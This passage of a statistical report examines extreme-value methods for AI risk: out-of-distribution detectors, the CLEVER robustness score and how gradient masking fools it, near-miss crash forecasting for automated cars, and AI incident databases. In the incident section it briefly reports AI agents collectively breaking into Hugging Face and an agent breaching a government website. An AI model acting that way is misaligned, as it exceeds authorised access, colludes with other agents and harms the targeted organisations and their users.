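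OpenMax has the same limitation. Bendale and Boult tuned its settings on training images and a sample of unknown ones, and they say that no experiment can optimise a threshold over everything unknown. They also prove that OpenMax rejects inputs far enough from the class centres in activation space, but unfamiliar images can land close to the centres, and images from classes similar to the known ones often do.

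### A provable safeguard

*Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (Atienza, Labreuche and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that is meant to guarantee more than a false-alarm rate. The method measures how far each training image is from its near neighbours of the same class in the network's internal representation, then fits a GPD to the largest of these distances for each class. The classifier abstains if a new image is too far from the training images of the class the network predicts.

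The guarantee concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause a mistake. Suppose an attacker alters an image from one class by an amount ε, and the classifier assigns it to another. The argument has three steps:

1. If the classifier does not abstain, the altered image lies within some distance A of a training image from the wrong class.
2. With high probability, the original image lies at least a distance B from that training image. The alteration must therefore have moved it by at least B − A in the internal representation.
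3. If the network stretches distances by at most a factor K, then ε is at least (B − A)/K.

For example, if A is 0.4, B is 1.0 and K is 20, an attack smaller than 0.03 will probably make the classifier abstain. If the best provable value of K is 2,000, the guarantee covers only attacks smaller than 0.0003.

The second step is the weakest. Atienza and colleagues describe B as coming from the minimum distance between images of the two classes, but their formula gives the distribution of the distance between a random pair. An attacker will look for images where the classes come close, so the probability in the guarantee should be calculated from the distribution of the minimum. The guarantee also relies on the fitted tails being correct.

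The guarantee against unfamiliar inputs holds largely by definition. Atienza and colleagues call an input OOD if it is extreme under the fitted distributions, and the classifier abstains on such inputs. An image of a new kind of object that is close to the training data does not count as OOD, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

One rival detector in their experiments is a useful comparison because it uses the plain distance to a near neighbour, without any GPD. The table gives the AUC on ImageNet with five sets of unfamiliar images. The AUC is the chance (in percent) that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher OOD score than a random familiar one.

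| Unfamiliar images | Highest softmax probability | Plain neighbour distance | GPD fitted to distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard | 72.5 | 62.8 | 61.9 |
| NINCO | 80.7 | 79.3 | 78.0 |
| iNaturalist | 87.8 | 84.6 | 85.3 |
| Textures | 82.8 | 96.1 | 95.9 |
| OpenImages-O | 85.2 | 86.4 | 85.8 |

The plain distance did slightly better on four of the five sets. Atienza and colleagues suggest that the separate fits do worse because each uses only one class's data. The GPD version held up better when they discarded much of the training set, which matters for a detector that has to store and search its training data.

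The AUC depends only on how a detector ranks inputs, and converting a single distance into a probability doesn't change the ranking. The GPD can affect the ranking here only because each class has its own fit. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of whether the fitted probabilities are accurate. Testing their accuracy would require measuring the false-alarm rates of the GPD and of an empirical quantile on the same held-out scores, which none of these three detector papers does.

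### CLEVER and the size of an attack

Extreme value theory can also be used to estimate how large an adversarial alteration must be to succeed. A successful attack shows only that an alteration of its size is enough, since a better attack might need a smaller one. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed a score, CLEVER, that estimates a size below which no attack can succeed.

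Let g be the classifier's margin, the activation of the predicted class minus that of a rival class. If g changes by at most L per unit of alteration, an alteration of size ε leaves a margin of at least g − L · ε. The rival class cannot win while ε is below

g/L

For a smooth network, L is the largest gradient norm of the margin near the input, which is hard to compute exactly. CLEVER samples many random points within a radius R of the input, records the largest gradient norm in each batch of points, and fits a reversed Weibull distribution to these maxima. It uses the upper limit of the fitted distribution as its estimate of L. The score is the margin divided by this estimate, capped at R.

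This use of the limit theorems is more natural than OpenMax's, because the data are block maxima of a bounded quantity. But boundedness alone does not guarantee a reversed Weibull limit, so Weng and colleagues checked the fit with Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests, which most of their examples passed. Spotorno and colleagues warn that a naive test of this kind is insufficient when the parameters were fitted to the same sample.

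Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that an estimate of a lower bound is not a lower bound. His counterexample first passes the input through a staircase function, which rounds each value to one of a few levels. The network's output is then flat almost everywhere, so nearly every sampled gradient is zero. In the example above, the score would jump from 0.5 to the maximum R, although an attacker could still change the network's answer by pushing values over the edge of a step.

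*On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng et al., 2018) modifies the procedure to address this counterexample. The staircase still runs normally, but its gradient is replaced with that of a smooth approximation, so that the sampled gradients again reflect the network behind it. This works when the tester knows which component hides the gradient, but the result is still an estimate, with no guarantee.

The estimate can also fail for smooth networks, because random sampling may miss a small steep region. If the region fills one-billionth of the volume around the input, half a million random points have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of hitting it. With a gradient norm of 40 there instead of 4, the formula guarantees the prediction only against input changes of up to 0.05, but the CLEVER score would still be about 0.5 if the samples missed the region.

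High dimensions make the problem worse. For a small colour image with 3,072 values, a ball with 99% of the sampling radius contains only about 4 in 10^14 of the volume. Almost all uniformly sampled points lie in the outermost 1% of the radius, so the fit describes gradients near the ball's surface. An attacker searches for the steep region directly, even if it is closer to the centre.

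## Can near misses stand in for crashes that have not happened?

Most junctions go months without a crash, and an automated car can drive a long way before its first one, but close calls are far more common. Since 2006, road safety researchers have fitted extreme value models to close calls and extrapolated to crashes. This is one of the longest-running attempts to forecast failures not yet observed.

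### From near misses to crashes per year

The usual measure of closeness is time to collision, the number of seconds until two vehicles would touch if neither changed speed or direction. A car 20 metres behind another and 10 metres per second faster has a time to collision of 2 seconds. The analyst records the smallest value in each encounter and negates it, so that larger values are more dangerous and a crash has the value zero.

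The analyst then fits a GPD to the encounters above a threshold u, such as −1.5 (closer than 1.5 seconds), or fits block maxima. Under the GPD, an encounter that passes u also reaches zero with probability (1 − ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ). If k encounters passed u in t hours of observation, and a year has T hours, then

crashes per year = (T/t) · k · (1 − ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ)

With block maxima, the chance of a crash in one block is 1 − exp(−(1 − ξb/a)^(−1/ξ)), where b is the location and a is the scale. The analyst adds these chances over all blocks and multiplies the total by T/t.

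Suppose ten hours of video show 200 encounters closer than 1.5 seconds, and the fitted σ is 0.2.

| Fitted ξ | Forecast crashes per year |
|---|---|
| −0.15 | 0 |
| −0.10 | 0.17 |
| −0.05 | 14 |
| 0 | 97 |

With 200 exceedances, the standard error of ξ is about 0.06, so a 95% interval around −0.10 includes the ξ in every row. Errors in σ would partly cancel errors in ξ, but the forecast is still very sensitive to ξ. The forecast also depends on the ten hours being typical of the whole year.

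Time to collision cannot be negative, but a distribution fitted to near misses can assign some probability to values below zero, and the method takes that probability as the chance of a crash. The estimate depends on the scale of measurement. The reciprocal of time to collision ranks encounters in the same order, but a crash then lies at infinity, so any fitted distribution would give it a probability of zero.

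### What the Waymo data measure

Researchers can estimate how dangerous a street is from near misses among the vehicles that an automated car's sensors record. Most of those vehicles have human drivers, so the estimate is weak evidence of how safely the automated car itself drives. To judge that, researchers need near misses that involve the automated car.

The best-known work on data from Waymo, a robotaxi company, estimates how dangerous streets are. In *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety*, Anis, Li and colleagues (2024) used recordings made in 2019 at six urban sites in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles, in 20-second segments with vehicle positions every tenth of a second. They treated each vehicle as a circle and projected the paths of each pair forward, assuming constant steering and acceleration. Each pair that came within 3 seconds of colliding counted as one block,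 which gave 45 to 108 blocks per site. They let the location and scale of the fitted distribution vary with the vehicles' speed and acceleration.

The data are anonymous, so Anis and colleagues had no crash records to check against. They instead compared the number of near misses the model predicted with the number in data held back from the fit.

| Closer than | Site 5: expected | Site 5: observed | Other five sites: expected | Other five sites: observed |
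|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 seconds | 1.9 | 2 | 6.9 | 4 |
| 0.5 seconds | 5.6 | 6 | 16.8 | 9 |
| 0.7 seconds | 16.7 | 23 | 32.3 | 15 |
| 0.9 seconds | 29.8 | 34 | 53.5 | 42 |

The paper concludes that the model overestimates the most severe near misses and underestimates milder ones. Its detailed results lean more toward overestimation. The model was too high in 38 of 48 comparisons, and 6 of the 10 underestimates came from site 5. Across all six sites, it predicted 4.8 encounters closer than 0.2 seconds, and the data contained 2. The check stops at 0.2 seconds, so it cannot show whether the crash probabilities are right.

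The fitted tail also changes with the choice of model. In Phoenix, the simplest model gave ξ = −0.55, which gives a tail that ends 0.02 seconds past the point of collision. When Anis and colleagues let the location and scale depend on speed and acceleration, ξ rose to about 0.02, which gives a tail with no upper limit. Scaling an estimate from 20 seconds of traffic to crashes per year would multiply any resulting difference by more than a million.

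*Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (Anis, Zhou and Lord, 2025), by three of the same researchers, extended the method to 28 sites on one road in Miami, using a different data set, Argoverse 2. It replaced the circles with rectangles and added near misses with kerbs and medians. The AUC was between 0.75 and 0.89, so the model ranked situations fairly well. But it predicts the risk that time to collision falls below a critical level, which is still a near miss. For encounters between vehicles at intersections, ξ was negative, so the fitted tail has an upper limit. If that limit is below zero, the model forecasts no crashes.

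### Forecasts checked against recorded crashes

In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) simulated an hour of traffic five times at each of five junctions in Leeds, England, matching traffic volumes to the real morning peak. They used two simulators, one with hand-written driving rules and one with a model trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic from 19 countries. They fitted generalized Pareto distributions (GPDs) to the near misses and compared the resulting crash forecasts with police records for 2021 to 2023, which contained 17 crashes.

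The rule-based simulator produced no useful forecasts. At four junctions its ξ was below −1, where the fit is invalid, and at the fifth it forecast zero crashes. Liu and colleagues suspect this happened because they used default settings, since earlier studies had tuned the same rules to each junction.

The learned simulator did better. When Liu and colleagues fitted each of the five simulated hours separately and averaged the forecasts, the result fell within the 95% interval for the recorded crash rate at all five junctions. Pooling the hours into one fit reduced that to three junctions. The table shows crashes per year for four of the junctions.

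| Junction | Recorded (95% interval) | Forecast, hours fitted separately | Forecast, hours pooled | Crashes in the learned simulation, scaled to a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 1.00 (0.21–2.92) | 1.79 | 0.01 | 0 |
| c | 0.67 (0.08–2.41) | 0.24 | 0.00 | 1,752 |
| d | 2.67 (1.15–5.25) | 4.25 | 2.11 | 47,304 |
| e | 0.33 (0.01–1.86) | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0 |

The score of five out of five is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the intervals are so wide that a guess of 1.5 crashes a year at every junction would have got the same score. However, the forecasts did identify junction d as the most dangerous, which a constant guess could not do.

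Pooling should have improved the forecasts, because each fit uses five times as much data. Averaging separate fits probably pushed the forecasts up, because one hour with a heavy fitted tail can outweigh four hours with light ones. In the pooled fit for junction c, the tail ended about 0.23 seconds short of a crash, so the forecast was zero crashes, although police had recorded two there.

Liu and colleagues' printed formula also omits k, the number of close encounters. If their calculation omitted it too, the agreement with police records is a coincidence. Including k would then raise the forecast at junction d from 2.11 crashes a year to 42, even with only 20 encounters beyond the threshold, about the fewest that a GPD fit can use.

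### Shortening the test of an automated car

Near misses could shorten the safety testing of automated cars. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) starts from the usual rule for failures that have not been seen. To show with 95% confidence that such failures occur at a rate below A, a car must drive a distance of about 3/A without one. In the United States, traffic crashes killed 1.26 people per 100 million vehicle miles in 2023, so showing that an automated car does better would take about 240 million miles without a death. After any failure, the developer may have to change the system and restart the test.

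Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce this distance, including fitting an extreme value model to the closest approaches. They call this method very promising and cite Åsljung and colleagues, who applied it to ordinary driving data. It gave collision rates consistent with traffic statistics, from far less driving than the failure-free test requires. But the results depended heavily on how they measured closeness and how they fitted the model.

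Betschinske and colleagues therefore approve the approach only under certain conditions. The data have to meet the mathematical requirements of the theory, and they say they could not assess this in general because it depends on the system and the measure. The measure also has to suit the failure, and they found no criteria for choosing one. Salah, Li and Wang (2026), in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*, likewise conclude that no single measure is valid for every type of conflict. For example, simple time to collision suits one car following another, but crossing paths need a two-dimensional version.

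An emergency braking system can also fail without a collision, by braking for no reason. A near miss is then a moment when it almost did so. Detecting such moments requires the system's internal signals, so an outside tester could not use the method. Betschinske and colleagues conclude that none of the ten approaches is broadly accepted or can fully replace road testing.

### When a crash is not a closer near miss

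Every forecast in this section assumes that a crash is a slightly more extreme version of a near miss. This is plausible for a driver who follows too closely. The driver brakes late many times and then crashes when they brake slightly later or the car in front stops slightly harder.

If an automated car never detects a lorry stopped across its lane, it does not brake at all. Its earlier encounters were with vehicles it had detected, and it may have kept a comfortable distance from all of them. ISO 21448, an international standard on the safety of driving functions that work as designed, covers this kind of failure, in which the system does not detect an object until a crash is unavoidable.

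A system that fails to detect a hazard can still narrowly miss it by luck. Suppose an undetected pedestrian is hit if they cross during a particular one-second window, and narrowly missed if they cross in the second before or after it. There will then be only two near misses for each crash. Near misses almost as rare as crashes give the analyst little to extrapolate from, and they may not occur in the test at all.

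The Leeds simulation provides a test of the assumption because the learned drivers sometimes crashed. At junction d they crashed 27 times in five simulated hours, which is equivalent to the 47,304 crashes a year in the table. Extrapolating from near misses in the same simulated traffic gave 2 to 4 crashes a year, which was too low for these drivers by a factor of more than 10,000. The estimate was close to the police records because the learned drivers' near misses resembled those of people, although their crashes did not. Liu and colleagues attribute the unrealistic crashes to the scarcity of crashes in the training data.

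Some of the simulated crashes may be artefacts of the simulator, and a real automated car has safeguards that these simulated drivers lacked. Even so, the result is a reason for caution when judging a learned driver by its near misses, because such a driver can have close calls much like a person's and still crash for reasons that those close calls do not reflect.

ISO 21448 allows developers to measure failures of detection separately:

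rate of failures = (rate of relevant objects) × (chance of missing each one)

If a relevant object appears every 10 kilometres and the system misses one in 10 million, it fails once in 100 million kilometres. Showing on the road that it misses fewer than one in 10 million takes about 30 million objects without a miss, or 300 million kilometres, which is as far as the car would have to drive to test the failure rate directly. A developer can reduce the driving by measuring the chance of a miss on other data, such as recordings from earlier cars. Betschinske and colleagues point out that the developer would then have to show that the older recordings represent what the new system will encounter, and they found no established way to correct the estimate if the recordings do not.

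## Do records of AI incidents support a heavy-tail claim?

Databases of AI incidents built from news reports currently neither support nor refute a heavy tail. Few of their entries state a loss, and severe incidents are probably more likely than mild ones to reach the news. Researchers can check crash forecasts against police records, which cover known roads and years, but nobody keeps a comparable register for other AI harms, so these databases are the nearest substitute.

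### What the databases contain

The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue to which members of the public and specialists submit news reports. Editors combine reports of the same event into one numbered incident. According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), the database defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. The catalogue held a little over 750 incidents in 2024. Its numbering had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026).

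The MIT AI Incident Tracker adds ratings to the same incidents. A language model reads the reports and rates the severity of ten kinds of harm, from physical injury to loss of privacy. The scale runs from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), as MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* explains. The tracker covers 1,600 incidents, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*

Two larger collections rely mostly on software. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* gathers events from news feeds and includes hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm. Its entries include a forecast that Germany will lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years, and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) searched hundreds of millions of news items, mostly in English and Chinese, and grouped the relevant ones into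 incidents.

| Source | Latest count | Severity recorded |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Numbering at 1618, July 2026 | Partial labels from separate projects |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | 1,600 | 1 to 5 in ten kinds of harm |
| OECD monitor | About 18,935 incidents and hazards, November 2026 | Kind of harm, without a size |
| RiskNet | 54,386 | Four risk levels taken from the EU AI Act |

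All four depend mainly on news, and RiskNet includes reports from the AI Incident Database. Agreement among them would therefore not be independent confirmation.

### Few entries state a loss

Atherton's roundup covers the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added from May to July 2026. Of the first 122 titles, seven include a sum of money. None includes a death count, although several describe a death. The full reports probably contain more figures, but nobody has compiled them.

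The seven sums are about $2,000, $13,000, $14,000, £140,000, $200,000, nearly $1 million and $75 million. With the smallest as the threshold, the Hill estimate of ξ is about 5, or α = 0.2. This would mean one in ten frauds above $2,000 exceeds $200 million, which is absurd. The sums measure different things. Most are what one victim lost, one is a transfer of crypto tokens by a trading bot, and the $75 million is what whole scam networks took in.

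A sum in a headline may not be a loss. The OECD monitor includes the case of a man in the UK who used ChatGPT to forge documents for a fake £154 million takeover bid. The £154 million is the size of the bid, not the amount investors lost.

Deaths are easier to count than financial losses but harder to attribute to an AI system. One of the 122 incidents concerns Google's earthquake alerts, which reportedly failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people during the 2023 earthquake in Turkey. The earthquake killed tens of thousands, and nobody knows how many of them better alerts would have saved. The death count for this incident could be zero or in the thousands, and estimates of the tail index depend heavily on the largest value.

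Reports of other incidents give large numbers that do not measure losses. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. To include this incident, a tail analysis would need an estimate of the losses to Hugging Face and its users, which these counts do not provide.

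A cost estimate would also leave out what worried observers most. Globaia's *Real-world incident record* quotes Ajeya Cotra on what appears to be the same attack, which she felt was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was judging what a similar event could become, so her assessment belongs with near misses rather than losses.

### The only published fit measures news coverage

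Two searches of the preprint server arXiv found no tail fitted to data on the harm caused by AI incidents, though journals, insurers' reports or news sites may contain one. The searches did find one power law fitted to AI incident records, but it describes the number of news reports per incident.

In *RiskNet*, Zhang and colleagues grouped 264,776 reports into 54,386 incidents, an average of 4.87 reports each. About 30% of the incidents had a single report, and the largest had 151. The survival function of reports per incident looked roughly straight on logarithmic axes, with a fitted exponent of about 2.53. The paper gives no threshold, goodness-of-fit test or comparison with a log-normal. It also doesn't say whether 2.53 is the exponent of the survival function or of the density. If it is the survival exponent, the fitted power law has finite variance. If it is the density exponent, the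 tail index α is 1.53 and the variance is infinite.

A power law with either value of α predicts more very large incidents than the data contain. About 1,900 incidents (3.5%) have more than 20 reports. If the power law held above 20 reports, about 11 incidents would have more than 151 reports with α = 2.53, and about 86 with α = 1.53, but none does. Zhang and colleagues call the distribution truncated and mention finite-size effects.

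The grouping software may have created the limit on group size. For each report, it ran two searches that each retrieved the 150 most similar reports, and it added a report to a group only if that report matched every existing member. The largest group has 151 reports, one more than a single search returns. This could be a coincidence, since the two searches together can return up to 300 candidates. Either way, the tail depends strongly on the grouping rule. A looser rule in a preliminary test produced one group of more than 260,000 reports.

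Even a sound fit to these article counts would describe press coverage rather than harm, because a celebrity deepfake may attract more articles than a fraud that ruins a family.

Heavy tails also enter models of AI losses as assumptions. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) gives the example of a warehouse where an AI-driven robot takes over a picking task. The model starts from a light-tailed gamma distribution fitted to conventional robots. With a small probability ε, it draws instead from a heavy-tailed distribution, such as a GPD with ξ above 0. Experts may choose ε and ξ by judgement and recalibrate them once data arrive. This is a reasonable way to plan for disasters, but because the model assumes a heavy tail, its output is not evidence that real losses have one.

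### A five-step scale can give any tail index

The MIT tracker's ratings are the most tempting data for a tail fit because every incident has them. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analysed an export of 10 June 2026 with 1,498 incidents. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents had a rating of 1 and 10 had a rating of 5. Suppose that the other 322 all have ratings of 2 to 4. Then 332 incidents are at level 2 or above and 10 are at level 5, so the slope between those two points on logarithmic axes gives

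α = ln(332/10) / ln(value of level 5 / value of level 2)

The numerator is 3.5. The denominator depends on what number the analyst assigns to each level.

| Values assigned to the levels | Level 5 ÷ level 2 | α |
|---|---|---|
| The labels 1 to 5 themselves | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Each level 10 times the last | 1,000 | 0.51 |
| Each level 100 times the last | 1,000,000 | 0.25 |

The first row implies a finite mean and variance, and the others imply an infinite mean. An analyst can obtain any α exactly by choosing the values assigned to the levels. If S_j is the share of incidents at level j or above, assigning level j the value S_j^(−1/α) puts all five points on a power law with index α. For α = 1.5, level 2 becomes 2.7 and level 5 becomes 28. Assigning −ln S_j instead puts the points exactly on an exponential distribution.

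*ERRORQUAKE* (2026) rates the severity of errors by 21 open-weight language models on a grid with eight positive levels. It states that claims about the limiting tail "are not available" on such a grid, and uses "heavy-tailed" to mean that the severity distribution falls more slowly than an exponential across the grid. By that definition, 17 of the 21 models were heavy-tailed. However, the comparison assumes a particular spacing between the levels, and a different spacing could change the count.

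Giudici and colleagues treat the ratings only as an order, which avoids assigning them values, but readers could easily mistake their results for evidence about tails. They report the "strongest concentration" for environmental harm, with an index of 0.4612. The index measures how unequally incidents are spread over the five levels. It would be 0.4619 if every incident had the same rating, so almost all the ratings for environmental harm must be identical, presumably at level 1. Giudici and colleagues caution that a higher index does not by itself mean greater severity.

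### Ratings with money attached

The levels cannot be relabelled when they have cut-offs in dollars or deaths. MIT FutureTech, a research group, surveyed experts using a version of the scale with such cut-offs.

| Level | Financial loss | Physical harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | Under $10,000 | No more than minor injuries |
| 2 Minor | $10,000 to $1 million | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths |
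| 3 Substantial | $1 million to $100 million | 1 to 99 deaths |
| 4 Severe | $100 million to $10 billion | Up to 1 million deaths |
| 5 Catastrophic | $100 billion or more | Over 1 million deaths |

If the tracker's cut-offs are similar to the survey's, each of its ten incidents of level-5 financial harm would have cost at least $100 billion, which the survey's scale describes as economic collapse. Ten such losses have not occurred, so either the tracker uses a different scale or its ratings are wrong.

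Rating errors could account for the whole upper end of the tail, since the ten top ratings make up only 0.7% of the incidents. Mylius, who built the rating tool, estimated from spot checks in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025) that about 20% of incidents may have a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. For some, the gap was much wider. On the survey's scale, an error of one point can mean a factor of 100 in money.

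Human raters are not a firm standard either. In a pilot described in MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers independently rated ten incidents for all ten kinds of harm. Their agreement was 0.31, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Several language models agreed with the reviewers' final consensus at least that well, though 0.31 is a low threshold.

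Even perfectly accurate ratings would lose information because each level spans a 100-fold range of losses. Under a power law with α = 1.5, only 100^(−1.5), or 1 in 1,000, of the incidents that reach one level would reach the next. Estimating α from such ratings takes about 21 times as many incidents as estimating it from the exact losses. For α = 0.5, it takes only 1.5 times as many.

An analyst also cannot pool the ten kinds of harm to obtain more data. Mylius claims no equivalence between levels in different categories, so a 4 for privacy and a 4 for physical harm need not represent the same amount of harm.

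### What counts as one incident

The databases also use different definitions of an incident. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre, requires a harm that can be directly linked to the behaviour of an AI system. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* compare this definition with the database's own, using the incidents that CSET has annotated. CSET's definition covers 59 of 82 incidents in information and communication and 21 of 28 in transport. An older set of severity labels, which the database still displays, uses "severe" for harms in which a few people were killed or almost killed, so it does not separate deaths from near misses.

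Severity per incident depends on how editors divide events. Suppose a system wrongly denies $1,000 to each of 10,000 people. An editor can record one incident of $10 million or 10,000 incidents of $1,000. Paeth and colleagues describe this choice for the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Editors of the researchers' database can record the scandal as one event or as a separate harm to each family. Two of the database's 2026 entries describe nearly identical scams that used AI images of a missing dog. Another entry covers more than 8,000 people whom Discord's moderation system wrongly banned.

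The mix of systems in the AI Incident Database has changed too. Booth (2026) reports in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that automated vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation were among the most common systems before 2023. Since then, incidents involving deepfake video have outnumbered all three combined. A sample that covers all these years mixes several populations, and a mixture of light-tailed distributions can look like a power law.

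The missing count of uses causes a different problem. The expected number of incidents worse than x in a year is

(number of uses) × (chance of an incident per use) × S(x)

The tail index describes only S(x), so an analyst could in principle estimate it without knowing the other two factors, but a forecast of disasters needs all three. Reports in the AI Incident Database rose by about 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and Atherton told Booth that closer media scrutiny explains part of the rise. Without the number of uses, we can't tell whether AI systems became more dangerous per use or people used them more.

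### How selective reporting changes the tail index

Suppose that severity truly follows a power law, so its density is proportional to x^(−α−1). Suppose also that the chance of an incident entering the database rises with its severity as c · x^β. The density of the recorded severities is then proportional to

x^(−α−1) · x^β = x^(−(α−β)−1)

The recorded losses follow a power law with index α − β if β is below α. With α = 2 and β = 0.5, their index is 1.5, so the tail looks heavier than it is. A β of 0.5 means a loss 100 times as large is 10 times as likely to be recorded, which seems plausible for news coverage.

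The records reveal only the difference α − β. If they show 1.5, the true index could be any of the following.

| β | Chance of recording a loss 100 times as large | True α | True variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0.3 times as high | 1.25 | Infinite |
| 0 | The same | 1.5 | Infinite |
| 0.5 | 10 times as high | 2.0 | Infinite, but only just |
| 1 | 100 times as high | 2.5 | Finite |

β could be negative if companies hide their largest losses or settle them privately. More records would not separate α from β, because a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of α − β.

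The probability of recording an incident cannot exceed 1, so the effect ends at the severity where every incident is recorded. Above that point, the records follow the true α again, but the point may lie far outside the data. If β is 0.5 and the chance of recording a $10,000 loss is 1 in 100, recording becomes certain only at $100 million. With a true α of 2, about 1 in 1.3 million of the recorded losses above $10,000 would be that large, so a catalogue of 1,600 incidents could not show this change.

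Selective reporting of this form cannot turn a light tail into a power law. An exponential severity distribution becomes a gamma distribution, which still has ξ = 0. A log-normal distribution remains log-normal with the same standard deviation of the logarithm, σ, but its median rises by a factor of e^(βσ²). For σ = 2 and β = 0.5, the median recorded loss is 7.4 times the true median.

Editors' choices also affect which incidents are recorded. Atherton describes working backwards through local news from Kosovo after reports of manipulated election videos. As a result, at least 15 of the 148 new incidents concern Kosovo. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

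### How wide the interval would be

Seven of 122 titles include a sum of money. At that rate, about 93 of all 1,618 entries would. Fitting only the largest fifth of those would leave 19 exceedances, roughly the fewest that Belzile and Davison recommend for any fit. The table shows the 95% interval for a GPD fit with an estimated ξ of 0.7.

| Exceedances | Incidents with a loss figure needed | 95% interval for ξ |
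|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | −0.05 to 1.45 |
| 50 | 250 | 0.23 to 1.17 |
| 100 | 500 | 0.37 to 1.03 |
| 311 | 1,555 | 0.51 to 0.89 |

The first row roughly matches the AI Incident Database today, and its interval runs from a tail with an upper limit to one with an infinite mean. At the 2026 rate, the database gains about 34 titles a year that include a sum of money, so reaching the last row would take more than 40 years. Even if the full reports contained three times as many figures as the titles, it would take more than a decade, and the systems would have changed by then. The intervals don't account for selective reporting or any of the other problems described above, so the real uncertainty is wider.

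The data are even sparser for automated-vehicle incidents alone. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) examined 75 of these incidents, using a rating of their effect on national security as a proxy for severity. It rated 96% of them negligible or minor, so only three fell outside those categories.

### What data would answer the question

First, to support a heavy-tail claim, each record would need a loss in one unit, either deaths or money, with fixed rules for attributing harm to the AI system and for dividing events into incidents. Sorting incidents into size bands is not enough. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* counts incidents in which more than 1,000 or more than 1 million people were harmed or exposed to risk, but someone exposed to a risk may have lost nothing.

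Second, someone would have to report every incident above a fixed threshold. The chance of recording would then be constant above the threshold, so β would be 0 there and the recorded incidents would have the true α. Missing incidents below the threshold would not affect the estimate of α.

Reporting laws are the most likely source of such data. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found that only China and the EU had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI by July 2025. China's rule concerns user complaints and illegal content. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires AI providers to report "serious incidents" to national regulators. California and New York had only bills then. California's has since become law as SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Mondaq reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE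 Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). After an OpenAI agent breached a government health website, Australia announced a regulator that will require rapid incident reports, according to the OECD monitor.

Booth notes that the EU and Californian laws require reports of only the most serious or safety-critical incidents. This makes sense for regulators with limited staff but works poorly for estimating a tail. If α = 1.5, lowering the threshold tenfold would bring in about 32 times as many reports. The threshold also has to be an amount, such as a loss of $1 million, because companies may disagree about what is "serious".

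Wei and Heim reviewed nine safety-critical industries in the United States and advise separating reporting systems meant for punishment from those meant for learning, because punitive systems tend to discourage voluntary reports. Estimating the tail requires complete reporting of losses, which a voluntary system is unlikely to deliver, and regulators would have to publish the figures or let researchers use them.

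Researchers could also measure β directly by comparing sources. If two independent sources contain n₁ and n₂ incidents, and m appear in both, the total is about n₁ · n₂/m. Repeating this for small and large losses shows how coverage changes with severity. If a source covers 10% of small losses and 50% of losses 100 times as large, β is ln 5/ln 100, or about 0.35. Wei and Heim cite a coverage estimate from aviation, that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States reach the official reporting systems. For AI, the second source would have to be something other than news, such as insurance claims or police fraud reports.

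Third, a forecast of disasters needs counts of use. Automated driving is closest to having all three kinds of data. Deaths and injuries have standard scales, companies can count miles, and the US road safety regulator collects crash reports under its Standing General Order, which *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* recommends as a source of severity data. For chatbots and agents, developers hold the counts of use. Wei and Heim list seven choices in designing a reporting system, including who reports, whether reporting is mandatory and what happens afterwards, but none concerns counts of use.

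## Can the tail of AI losses be inferred from other kinds of loss?

Few AI incidents have a loss figure, so some modellers use data on other losses that have longer records. They reason that AI failures resemble data breaches and bank errors, whose losses are often heavy-tailed, so AI losses probably are too. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* proposes borrowing distributions from "phenomena analogous to AI" until AI data are available.

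Thousands of firms may rely on one AI model, so a single fault can hurt them all at once. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems in business use, includes the failure of a shared component among the scenarios that a firm should plan for.

Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, collected many published estimates of the tail index α.

| Kind of loss | Estimated α |
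|---|---|
| Cyber losses | 0.6–0.7 |
| Nuclear power accidents | 0.6–0.7 |
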